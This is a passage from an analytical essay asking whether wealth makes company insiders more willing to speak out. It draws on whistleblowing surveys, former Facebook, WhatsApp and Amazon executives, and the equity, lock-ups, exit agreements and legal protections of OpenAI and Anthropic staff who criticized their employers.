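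The federal survey also did not ask about savings, so the studies of unemployment insurance are better evidence on this point.

The measures of morality have weaknesses too. One question about concern for others was whether employees would stand up for other people's rights even if it brought them ridicule, so those who said yes had almost described themselves as whistleblowers. The loyalty questions were about getting a colleague in trouble, harming relationships with coworkers and being seen as disloyal, so they partly measured fear of social punishment. The effect of loyalty also became too small to be sure of once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

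Adding supervisory status, education and years of service did not significantly improve the predictions, although the result was close enough to the usual significance threshold that a modest effect is possible. This doesn't directly contradict Kennedy and Anderson, because the analysis already included loyalty and satisfaction with leaders, which may account for much of the effect of rank.

Of the 1,764 whistleblowers, 359 had gone outside their agency, and 272 of those had also reported internally. Neither concern for others nor loyalty clearly predicted who went outside. People were more likely to report only internally if they thought their organization was fair and if it had taught them how to report. Conviction seems to have affected whether employees spoke, and their trust in the organization affected where they took the complaint. If the same holds in private companies, a rich insider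 who trusts her chief executive would be more likely to take a concern to him than to a newspaper.

About 60 percent of the wrongdoing involved waste, such as badly managed programs. Only 4 percent involved a danger to public health or safety, so the survey provides little evidence on the kind of warning an engineer might give about a hazardous product.

### Intentions and actual reports

People tend to misjudge what drives whistleblowers. In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about 14 topics concerning their values and workplaces, and only afterwards whether they would report unethical behavior at work. This order made it harder for participants to adjust their stated values to fit their decision. Only loyalty and concern for others predicted whether participants said they would report. But when the same participants rated how important each topic would be,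 they rated protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and the organization's fairness highest. Concern for others came ninth and loyalty eleventh.

If people overestimate how much fear stops others from speaking out, they will also overestimate how much wealth would help. This may partly explain the belief that rich employees must be freer to speak. But the study had only 150 participants, so it could have missed small effects of fear, and imagining a report is much less frightening than making one.

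In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had reported it. In the federal survey, for example, fear of reprisal made employees say they were less likely to report in future, but it did not distinguish those who had reported from those who had not.

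Even good character does not reliably predict whether someone will report wrongdoing. People who score higher on tests of moral reasoning say they would be more likely to report it in hypothetical scenarios, but Miceli, Dozier and Near (1991) found that they were less likely to do so in a field experiment where participants had a real chance to report. When Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange (2012) let people report an unethical request, only 9.4 percent did.

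## Technology executives who criticized their companies after cashing out

Few of the people in these surveys and experiments were rich, so the results offer little evidence on how people behave after making a fortune at a company. Several technology executives have made such fortunes and then criticized the companies in public. Three of the five in the table first did so more than five years after they could sell their shares, which is later than one would expect if the money had freed them to speak.

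| Executive | Left | Payout | First prominent criticism | Delay | Known to have given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sean Parker, Facebook's first president | Mid-2000s | Held 4% of Facebook when it listed in May 2012 | November 2017 | About 5½ years after the listing | Nothing |
| Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's head of user growth | 2011 | Could sell after the 2012 listing | November 2017 | About 5½ years after the listing | Nothing |
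| Chris Hughes, Facebook co-founder | 2007 | Sold about $500 million of shares in 2012 | May 2019 | About 7 years | Nothing |
| Brian Acton, WhatsApp co-founder | September 2017 | Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014; his last shares had not vested when he left | March 2018 | About 4 years after the deal, 6 months after leaving | About $850 million in unvested shares |
| Tim Bray, Amazon vice president | May 2020 | Shares vested regularly while he worked there | May 2020 | Days after leaving | Over $1 million in pay and unvested shares |

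Press reports of Parker's and Palihapitiya's remarks don't say when they sold their shares, so the table counts from the listing.

### Facebook's early leaders

Sean Parker's Facebook stake was worth $3.4 billion when the company went public, according to CJR's *I regret my role at Facebook, but I’m keeping the money* (2019). In 2017, Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook* reported him saying that he, Mark Zuckerberg and others who built social media had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". "And we did it anyway," he added. *Sean Parker Wonders What Facebook Is ‘Doing to Our Children’s Brains’* (Huddleston, 2017) quoted him as saying he had become "something of a conscientious objector" to social media.

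Palihapitiya told a Stanford business school audience the same month that he felt "tremendous guilt". His remarks attracted little attention until The Verge found them in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Social media is ripping apart society, says former Facebook executive* (2017). Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, called him, and he later described the company as "a force for good in the world". CJR put his fortune at about $1 billion, and he had left Facebook six years earlier, so Sandberg could hardly have threatened his livelihood. He may have softened his criticism because he thought he had gone too far, or out of friendship or concern for his business relationships, two pressures against which savings offer little protection.

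Hughes, Zuckerberg's roommate at Harvard, called for the government to break up Facebook. He said he no longer owned any of the company, according to Associated Press' *Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes* (2019). The New York Times' *Inside Chris Hughes's campaign to break up Facebook* reported that he also took his case to a dozen lawmakers and regulators, including officials at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC sued Facebook in 2020 and sought a breakup, but some officials had been interested in the company's power before they met Hughes, so it's hard to say how much he contributed.

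The timing suggests that selling shares did not by itself turn Hughes, Parker and Palihapitiya into critics. In *It's Time to Break Up Facebook*, Hughes (2019) describes a friendly visit to Zuckerberg's home in summer 2017, five years after Hughes cashed out. Parker and Palihapitiya both spoke about a year after the 2016 US election, when many people were already accusing Facebook of spreading propaganda. Public opinion, or a change in their own views, explains the timing better than the end of a lock-up does. Wealth may still have made it easier for them to speak once they wanted to.

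All three also expressed some regret about their part in what Facebook became. In the earlier model, such regret would raise B, the value an insider places on speaking.

### The founders of WhatsApp

When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp, it paid mostly in cash and shares but also set aside $3 billion in restricted stock units for WhatsApp's founders and staff. The units vested over four years (Facebook, 2014). Co-founder Brian Acton left before all of his had vested, after disagreements over advertising and privacy. CBS News' *WhatsApp co-founder* says leaving cost him $850 million, a figure from Forbes, while the Wall Street Journal put it at $900 million.

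A clause in his contract allowed him to leave with all his shares if Facebook introduced "additional monetization initiatives" and he was still employed when they took effect. Newser's *WhatsApp Founders Walked Away From $1.3B* reports that he tried at first to use it. He was then worth about $3 billion. Under logarithmic utility, giving up another $850 million would reduce his utility by 0.25 units, about as much as Ben, the insider with $1 million in savings, would lose by giving up $283,000.

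Acton lost the shares because he left Facebook, and he would have lost them even if he had never mentioned the company again. His sacrifice is good evidence that he badly wanted to leave, but it doesn't show how much he would have risked to criticize the company.

Acton first attacked Facebook publicly in March 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of users. He tweeted "It is time. #deletefacebook", using a hashtag that was already trending, according to Fortune (2018). In a fuller account to Forbes that September, he said Facebook had coached him to tell European regulators that linking WhatsApp to its other platforms would be difficult, while it was exploring how to do so. According to Axios' *What they're saying* (2018), regulators had fined the company for misleading them.

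David Marcus, a Facebook executive, disputed parts of Acton's account and wrote that it was "low-class" to attack "the people and company that made you a billionaire". Executives who criticize the company that made them rich can expect this accusation even after selling all their shares.

Acton's co-founder, Jan Koum, had similar concerns about privacy and the same kind of award, but he stayed on the payroll into August 2018 after announcing at the end of April that he was leaving. His announcement said only that it was time to move on. He still had 5.8 million unvested shares, worth $997.5 million, according to Fortune (2018), and would lose them if he resigned before mid-May. CNBC's *The WhatsApp founder who left Facebook is still employed* reported that he appeared to be waiting for shares to vest. Staying through the May and August vesting dates would have brought him about $650 million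 at the April share price.

Both founders were rich enough never to work again, so financial insecurity can't explain why Koum was more careful. A large unvested award seems to have influenced when he left, even though he didn't need the money.

Acton did not consistently oppose the company. In May 2025, Meta (formerly Facebook) called him as a witness in the FTC's case. NDTV's *WhatsApp Had No Plans To Compete With Facebook* reports that he supported one of Meta's main arguments by testifying that WhatsApp had never planned to become a social network. He also said he had opposed a business version of WhatsApp because it would weaken the app's encryption. Facebook introduced the business version after he left.

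### Tim Bray's resignation from Amazon

Bray resigned over Amazon's treatment of employees who had raised concerns about Covid-19 in its warehouses. On April 10, 2020, the company fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two office employees who had helped organize a video call with warehouse workers. In *Leaving Amazon*, Bray (2020) writes that he first objected through "the proper channels". When that failed, he felt that staying as a vice president would mean approving of what Amazon had done. His last day was May 1, and he published his reasons within days.

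Bray expected to lose more than $1 million before tax, which Fortune's *Amazon executive quits to protest recent warehouse firings* (2020) describes as salary and unvested stock. Like Acton, he would have lost just as much if he had resigned silently. But Bray criticized Amazon immediately, without waiting for a scandal to make it easier.

In 2019, while he still had unvested shares, he took a smaller risk by signing an open letter that urged Amazon to do more about climate change. The company was unlikely to single him out among the 8,702 employees who signed, though it did threaten to dismiss some of the campaign's leaders.

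Bray's skills probably protected him as much as his savings did. He wrote that anyone unhappy at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing division where he worked, could "walk across the street" to an equally well-paid job. Weise (2020) reports in *The Amazon Critic Who Saw Its Power From the Inside* that recruiters were among those who contacted him within hours of his post. The post drew hundreds of thousands of views, members of Congress soon cited it, and Bray went on to argue for breaking Amazon up.

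In Bray's account, warehouse workers with much less money had complained about safety before he did, and Amazon had fired one who was organizing for better conditions. The virus put them in personal danger, which gave them a stronger reason to speak than he had. So people without money to fall back on do sometimes speak first, even when they are easy to replace.

### Frances Haugen's savings and Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance

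Frances Haugen, a data scientist, left Facebook in May 2021. That October she revealed on television that she was the whistleblower who had accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, and two days later she testified to Congress. She told The New York Times that she would be fine "for the foreseeable future" because she "did buy crypto at the right time" (Sankaran, 2021, *FB whistleblower says she currently supports herself thanks to crypto investments*).

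Her cryptocurrency was secure in a way that Facebook shares would not have been. Her remark explains how she supported herself afterwards, but it doesn't show that she would have stayed silent without the money. A possible reward was another incentive. According to The Markup, whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case by the Securities and Exchange Commission receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the agency recovers.

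A payout can also come with a promise to keep quiet. After Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in 2017, she accepted a severance payment and agreed not to disparage the company. In her 2025 memoir, *Careless People*, she accuses Zuckerberg and other executives of cruelty and describes his alleged efforts to please Chinese officials. Meta, which says the book is full of false claims, obtained an emergency order barring her from promoting it. Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026 to overturn the order, arguing that she had signed the agreement under duress. According to her lawsuit, Meta wants $50,000 for each breach (Ortutay, 2026, *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'*).

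At $50,000 per breach, 13 breaches would cost $650,000, which is all the secure wealth of Ana, the hypothetical engineer. An agreement like this puts money that a former employee already has in the bank at risk again. Wynn-Williams spoke out roughly eight years after leaving, and she may have lost more by doing so than the billionaires lost by criticizing Facebook.

### The executives missing from the list

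Like most case histories, these leave out the rich insiders who kept quiet, so they can't show whether wealth makes people more outspoken. Fame makes the problem worse because journalists write more about well-known critics. Suppose a stock market listing makes 1,000 employees rich and leaves out another 10,000, and one in 200 of each group later criticizes the company. That gives 5 rich critics and 50 others. If journalists write about 4 of the rich critics but only 2 of the others, a reader would conclude that rich employees are 20 times as likely to speak out, although the two groups are equally likely to do so.

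Some executives stay silent for years before speaking out. Instagram's founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, gave no reason when they left Facebook in September 2018. According to *Did WhatsApp really need Meta?*, Systrom gave "mostly blistering testimony" against Meta at the FTC trial in 2025. A researcher who collected cases in 2024 could easily have classified him as silent.

A long delay also has several possible explanations. Hughes regretted not having thought more about how Facebook's news feed could influence elections, which suggests that he changed his mind. Parker, by contrast, said he understood at the time what he was building. Others may have acquired new interests. Acton had put $50 million into Signal, a messaging app that competes with WhatsApp, before he told people to delete Facebook. Finally, a critic may wait until speaking is safer, such as when millions of other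 people are already attacking the company.

### Whether late criticism is cheap

CJR complained that public remorse had become almost a cottage industry among former Facebook executives, who kept their money. It argued that few of them had funded alternatives to Facebook or tried to repair the damage. Asked about returning his fortune, Hughes said that he and his husband planned to give away "essentially all of it" in their lifetimes, though not specifically to counter Facebook. The Conversationalist's *The Prodigal Techbro* (2020) similarly complains that such stories skip straight from an executive's past at a harmful company to his present as a moral authority. Attention to repentant executives may also leave less for people like Cunningham and Costa, who objected while they could still lose their jobs.

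The earlier model partly supports this charge. An outsider can infer that an insider cares a great deal if he knows she gave up a lot to speak, but only that she cares a little if she gave up almost nothing. By this measure, Parker's remarks are much weaker evidence of conviction than Bray's resignation.

Executives who risked little by speaking out can still say something true and useful. Someone who has sold all her shares no longer has a financial reason to protect the company's reputation, which may make her more believable than a colleague who still owns some. Outsiders can also check a factual claim without knowing what the speaker risked by making it.

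Former insiders have been useful witnesses in recent trials over harm to children. Brian Boland, a former vice president who spent 11 years at Meta, told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that the company's leaders consistently put growth and advertising revenue ahead of safety (Daily Journal, *Former Meta vice president says growth trumped user safety*, 2026). Arturo Béjar, another former employee, testified for a group of states that Meta's culture made it "practically impossible" to introduce features that addressed safety. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) calls him a linchpin witness. Neither report gives the men's earnings from Meta shares, so the reports are evidence that late testimony is valuable, but not that wealth makes insiders more willing to give it.

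How much outsiders learn depends on what the critic knows and how recently she learned it. Acton described a specific instruction about what to tell regulators. Parker revealed what the designers had intended, but years after billions of people had started using the product. Hughes called for a breakup 12 years after he left, so his article was mainly a policy argument that an informed outsider could also have made. A former executive who waits until her last shares vest may still reveal something important, but the people it could have protected will have lacked that information while she waited.

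## What AI lab staff own, when they can sell it and how they can lose it

Sean Parker and Chris Hughes had long been free to sell their Facebook shares by the time they criticized the company. Many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have become rich on paper, but they have sold only part of their equity, and some of the rest has not yet vested.

### Tender offers at the two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff sell shares while the companies were still private. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites The Information's estimate that early employees and investors at the two labs sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. OpenAI held at least eight sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic first bought back shares in May 2025 and arranged another sale in early 2026. If the estimates are right, Anthropic's sellers received at most about $5 billion. In June 2026 OpenAI was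 planning another sale while preparing for its own stock market listing.

These sales gave staff secure wealth, but those who sold early missed large gains. Investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion around the time of the first buyback and at $1.5 trillion when it listed, about 26 times as much. The price of each share rose less, because the company issued new shares in between. Even so, an employee who sold $1 million of shares in 2025 may have given up more than $10 million. Colleagues who saw this may be slower to sell, which would leave more of their wealth dependent on the company.

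### What the $232 billion includes

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the combined wealth of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each.

The seven founders have little effect on this average because the total behind it excludes shares that people already own outright, which is how the founders hold nearly all of theirs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the total is the share price multiplied by the sum of 1.774 billion shares under option and 1.027 billion restricted stock units. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders have about 1.69 billion shares between them, worth $140 billion at the listing price. Only about 20 million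 of these were options or stock units due to vest soon.

The founders also have newer grants. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each received about 4.3 million options and stock units in 2026, and infers that the other five have the same awards. Even with these grants, the founders account for less than 2 percent of the $232 billion. Excluding the founders, the average would be about $43 million.

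The average is also misleading because most of the money depends on staying at the company. 财闻's *史上最大IPO”，将造就数千名百万富翁* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says option holders had a paper gain of $119 billion at the end of September, about $73 billion of it on vested options. The table applies the same proportion to the listing price. It subtracts the roughly $5 billion staff would have to pay to exercise their options, but not tax.

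| Part of the total | Value at $83 a share | Does the holder keep it if she leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Vested options | About $87 billion | Normally yes |
| Unvested options | About $55 billion | Normally no |
| Restricted stock units | About $85 billion | Normally no, because none of these had vested |

On these figures, staff would have lost about 62 percent of the total by leaving on the day of the listing. Some of the vested options probably belong to former employees, so current staff may have stood to lose an even larger share. But the total omits shares that employees bought earlier by exercising options.

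Anthropic has not disclosed how its awards are distributed, and outside estimates vary. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026) estimates that about 400 workers have more than $100 million. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private company shares, that about 600 people had passed $100 million and up to 2,800 had passed $10 million. If Hill is right, the median employee holds about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

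The research firm Sacra, which counted only vested equity and used a slightly lower valuation, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million before tax, according to 财闻. So a typical employee might have $10 million on paper, with only about a tenth of it vested.

Rapid hiring explains much of the difference. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five had worked there for less than two years. Under the usual four-year schedule, less than half of their first grant would have vested. Early staff are much better off, whatever their rank. Some administrative and entry-level employees from the first years hold options with an exercise price below $1.

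### When staff can sell

Anthropic's lock-up allowed staff other than the founders to sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day. They can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its results for 2026. The table shows a fully vested holding worth $44 million, assuming that the share price stays at $83 and that the employee sells as much as she can and has no other savings. It ignores tax, which would not change the ratio if the same rate applied to the whole holding.

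| Stage | Sold at this stage | Secure wealth | Still exposed | Ratio of stake to secure wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trading day | $4.4 million | $4.4 million | $39.6 million | 9 |
| After the 2026 results | $15.4 million | $19.8 million | $24.2 million | 1.2 |

With logarithmic utility, losing everything she has not sold would lower her utility by 2.30 units after the first sale and 0.80 after the second. If people respond to the ratio as they do in the earlier model, staff should start to feel much freer to speak out in the months after the 2026 results.

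MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that up to 315 million shares held by non-founder directors, officers, current and former staff, and consultants became eligible for sale on the first day. At $83 a share, they were worth about $26 billion, nearly twice the total of all earlier private sales at both labs. Nobody outside knows how many the holders sold. Other restricted shares become eligible on four dates between December 15 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion become eligible after the 2026 results, and the company then releases more after each earnings report until holders can sell them all.

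Former employees are in the same group as current ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the 10 percent limit applies to everything the group holds under the lock-up. A listing removes one source of pressure on people who have left, because they can then sell to anyone once the lock-up allows, whereas before it they needed the company's permission to join a tender offer.

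The share price can change a lot while staff wait to sell. Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on November 25 and $111.78 on December 2, according to *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026). The unsold shares in the example would have gained almost $14 million in that week. The average 2.8 percent fall after a whistleblowing announcement would cost their owner about $1.5 million. Someone used to swings of this size might not worry much about how her own criticism would affect the price.

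Even after a lock-up ends, an employee who knows something important that investors don't can't legally sell, because that would be insider trading. A preset trading plan can avoid this by fixing sales in advance, when the seller has no inside information. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic had considered requiring ordinary staff to sell this way. Such a plan would keep adding to an employee's secure wealth even after she discovered a problem, but it would also stop her from selling quickly once she decided to speak.

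Anthropic's founders separately raised nearly $2 billion from the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That is a little over 1 percent of what they own, and they have pledged to give most of their shares away.

### An early hire, a recent hire and a tender offer seller

Three hypothetical employees show how differently the same boom can affect people. Jana joined Anthropic in 2023. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*, staff hired that year have nine-figure holdings and could sell up to $25 million on the first day. Jana sold the full $25 million. Karim joined a year before the listing with a grant now worth $8 million. A quarter of it has vested, and he sold a tenth of his vested shares. Lea works at OpenAI and made $10 million in tender offers. None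 of them has other savings, and the table ignores tax.

| Employee | Secure wealth | Vested, not sold | Unvested | Ratio of stake to secure wealth | Utility lost if the whole stake goes | Utility lost if only unvested shares go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | $25 million | $225 million | $20 million | 9.8 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
| Karim | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million | 39 | 3.69 | 1.39 |
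| Lea | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | 2 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Dismissal would normally cost Jana only the unvested part of her stake, less than a tenth of her wealth. She would lose the whole stake only if the shares became worthless or the company could take back vested shares. If speaking out carried a 25 percent chance of dismissal, she would do it for a B of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for Lea and 0.35 for Karim. Going by the ratio alone, which treats the whole stake as at risk, Lea should be the boldest, although Jana is nine times as rich.

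Jana's $25 million would also be enough for most people to live on for the rest of their lives. If relative risk aversion is 2 rather than 1, losing everything else would reduce her utility by 0.04 units and Karim's by 4.9. The model therefore predicts that early hires have little to fear from speaking out, even before they sell most of their shares. Recent hires, who make up most of the staff, have much more to fear.

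This leaves out loss aversion and loyalty, which may both affect Jana more than Karim. She has had longer to think of the money as hers and to grow close to the company's leaders.

### Leaving and dismissal

Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a critic who loses her job and her unvested shares may find it hard to prove that her criticism was the cause. Even the Amodeis' newer stock units vest quarterly only while they remain at Anthropic, but these units are worth little compared with the shares they already own.

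The first vesting date can matter to new staff such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before reaching his. If Karim had faced a six-month cliff, $1 million of his $8 million grant would have vested in one day, and he would have had a strong reason to avoid controversy in the weeks before. Without a cliff, about $167,000 would vest each month from the start. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its six-month cliff for new employees. This removes the sudden jump, but most of a new grant still depends on staying at the company.

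Companies often give departing employees only a few months to exercise vested options, and exercising them can trigger a large tax bill while the lock-up still prevents them from selling enough shares to pay it. An employee might therefore delay resigning, or starting a public argument that could force her out, until she has the cash.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI could also threaten equity that had already vested. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and not to reveal the promise. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Company documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from tender offers, leaving them with equity they had no practical way to sell.

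Such terms could greatly weaken a leaver's incentive to speak out. Suppose Ana, the engineer from the earlier examples, resigned with $650,000 in secure wealth and $2 million in vested shares. Under terms like OpenAI's, criticizing the company could cost her the full $2 million, or 1.41 units of utility. If she could keep the shares and their price fell by 2.8 percent, she would lose only 0.02 units. Savings from earlier sales would have made the threat less serious, but a recent leaver who had never taken part in a tender offer could have lost almost all their wealth.

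After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit documents and told former employees it would not hold them to their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. The agreements may still have kept people quiet, because a threat can work without being carried out. At least one researcher had already refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

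OpenAI also changed its rules on share sales. CNBC reported in June 2024 that some earlier tender offers had limited former employees to $2 million in sales, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, and that the company would now treat the two groups the same. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy for staff who want to raise concerns.

Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements, though there was no public report that it had threatened vested equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company was removing the promises from its standard agreements and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

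These changes make criticism safer, but staff at both labs still have a duty to protect confidential information. A former employee can say she thinks her old company is reckless, but if she supports the claim with internal test results, she may face a lawsuit, and possibly a clawback of shares if her grant allows it.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees at companies that develop the most advanced AI models if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The report must concern a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than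 50 people. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

The law doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and its special protections exclude contractors and employees without safety duties. An executive assistant who reads an alarming memo would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The act could help someone who believes Anthropic has misled investors about safety, but it would not help if the company had described a danger accurately and gone ahead anyway.

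A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover AI workers more broadly, including contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect workers who report serious security flaws or dangers to public safety, and they could not sign these rights away. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

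The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. These rules don't cover a danger that involves no breach of the act, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use European protections against an American employer.

Legal protection is also slow. If Anthropic dismissed Karim for a report that SB 53 covers, he could sue, but he would immediately lose access to his $6 million in unvested shares and might wait years for a judgment. In the meantime, he would have $200,000 in savings and $1.8 million in vested shares, most of which he could not yet sell.

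## AI lab insiders who spoke out and what they had at stake

Jana, Karim and Lea are invented. Real AI lab staff who criticize their employers seldom disclose what they own. Among the best-known critics, only Daniel Kokotajlo's holding is public in any detail. The record still shows whether each person spoke out before or after leaving, and often what they gave up.

### Critics who left in 2023 and 2024

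Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect Google, which he said had acted responsibly. Google had bought his three-person company for $44 million ten years earlier, and because Google is publicly traded, he could sell his shares as they vested. He could probably have afforded to speak long before he did, but his opinion had changed. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was decades away and no longer did. Having savings did not remove his concern for his employer, which was his reason for resigning first.

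Several OpenAI staff criticized the company when they left a year later. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control AI more capable than people, said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, criticized the company when she announced her departure days later. Leike soon joined Anthropic. Someone with his skills loses little salary by resigning but normally forfeits unvested equity. His new employer's shares may also gain value if people believe his criticism of the old one.

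Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement, though departing employees who refused could lose their vested equity. Press reports valued his equity at about $1.7 million, and he put it at roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth, which would leave about $300,000. Under logarithmic utility, losing the equity would have lowered his utility by 1.90 units, close to the 1.99 that Ana risks, and he thought the loss was nearly certain. Under the earlier model, he would be one of the last people to speak, long after an early hire like Jana. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, so he kept the equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

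In June 2024 he and 12 others published a letter asking AI companies to stop suppressing criticism and to let staff report dangers anonymously. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) described the signatories as current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Most of the former employees gave theirs, and by then OpenAI had told people who had left that it would not enforce the old promises. The signatories spoke more openly when they had less to lose, as the theory of a stake at risk predicts, but nothing suggests that those who gave their names were richer.

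### A statement that chief executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gathered far more names two years later. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and later press counts approached 1,400. Despite the number of signatures, it is weak evidence of dissent.

The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. They didn't accuse any company of wrongdoing or call for an immediate slowdown. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* described the letter as a call to regulate the technology and "rein in Big Tech", which goes well beyond the text.

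Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the head of her company, and several labs have since publicly supported pacing AI development. In the earlier model, p was close to zero, so anyone who cared even slightly would sign, whatever her savings. Some people may have signed because it would have looked odd not to. By contrast, the Amazon staff who signed the 2019 climate letter were making demands of their own management.

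Signing could even benefit shareholders, because a slowdown that binds every company hurts each one less than stopping alone would. A company that is ahead may also gain if its rivals have to slow down too.

The 76 signatories who added personal comments give somewhat better evidence, because they chose their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that no company would stop on its own. His comment is stronger than the joint statement, although he blamed the whole industry rather than his employer.

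### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was a more direct attack. He was 27 and relatively junior, and had worked on training AI models at OpenAI before his four months at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, but *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he still owned equity in OpenAI.

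That detail complicates the idea that Coxon could speak freely because he had no stake. His resignation post accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Once he had left, nothing he said about Anthropic could cost him Anthropic shares, but he was also criticizing the other company, which he partly owned, while it prepared for a stock market listing. Nobody has reported how large his holding is. A warning that led to strict regulation might reduce the value of his shares, whereas one that mainly hurt Anthropic might increase it.

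The size of his forfeited grant isn't public either. If it resembled Karim's $8 million over four years, he could have waited two more months, received $1 million, and then resigned and published the same post. Like Brian Acton and Tim Bray, he lost unvested equity by leaving, not by speaking out. But his timing does show that he cared less about the money than about leaving at once or being able to say he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. The sacrifice may have made people more willing to believe him. His post had more than 115 million views within days.

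He was also more measured than the post suggests. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors but worried that it would.

Two colleagues then endorsed his main claim while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at "greater than 10 percent" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). KSL reported the figure as under 10 percent, which contradicts his own words. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence safe. He later pointed out that, according to the company's risk report, present systems pose little danger of this kind. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and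 fear of less responsible competitors.

Marks also said that more senior employees were more concerned. This is compatible with Kennedy and Anderson's finding that people of higher rank object less to unethical practices. A senior researcher can be very worried about AI and still approve of what her company is doing if she thinks a worse company would otherwise develop powerful AI first.

Hubinger and Marks spoke about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, when staff had sold only a small part of their equity. If a large stake reliably kept people quiet, employees should have been especially quiet then. The most likely reason the two men spoke anyway is that neither expected to be punished. Amodei had said in February that something would go wrong with someone's AI system, and Anthropic responded to Coxon with a statement about its openness about risks. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety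 concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that after Hubinger's post, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Hubinger's and Marks's posts show that employees could repeat a frightening claim their chief executive largely shared, but not how either man would act if the company objected.

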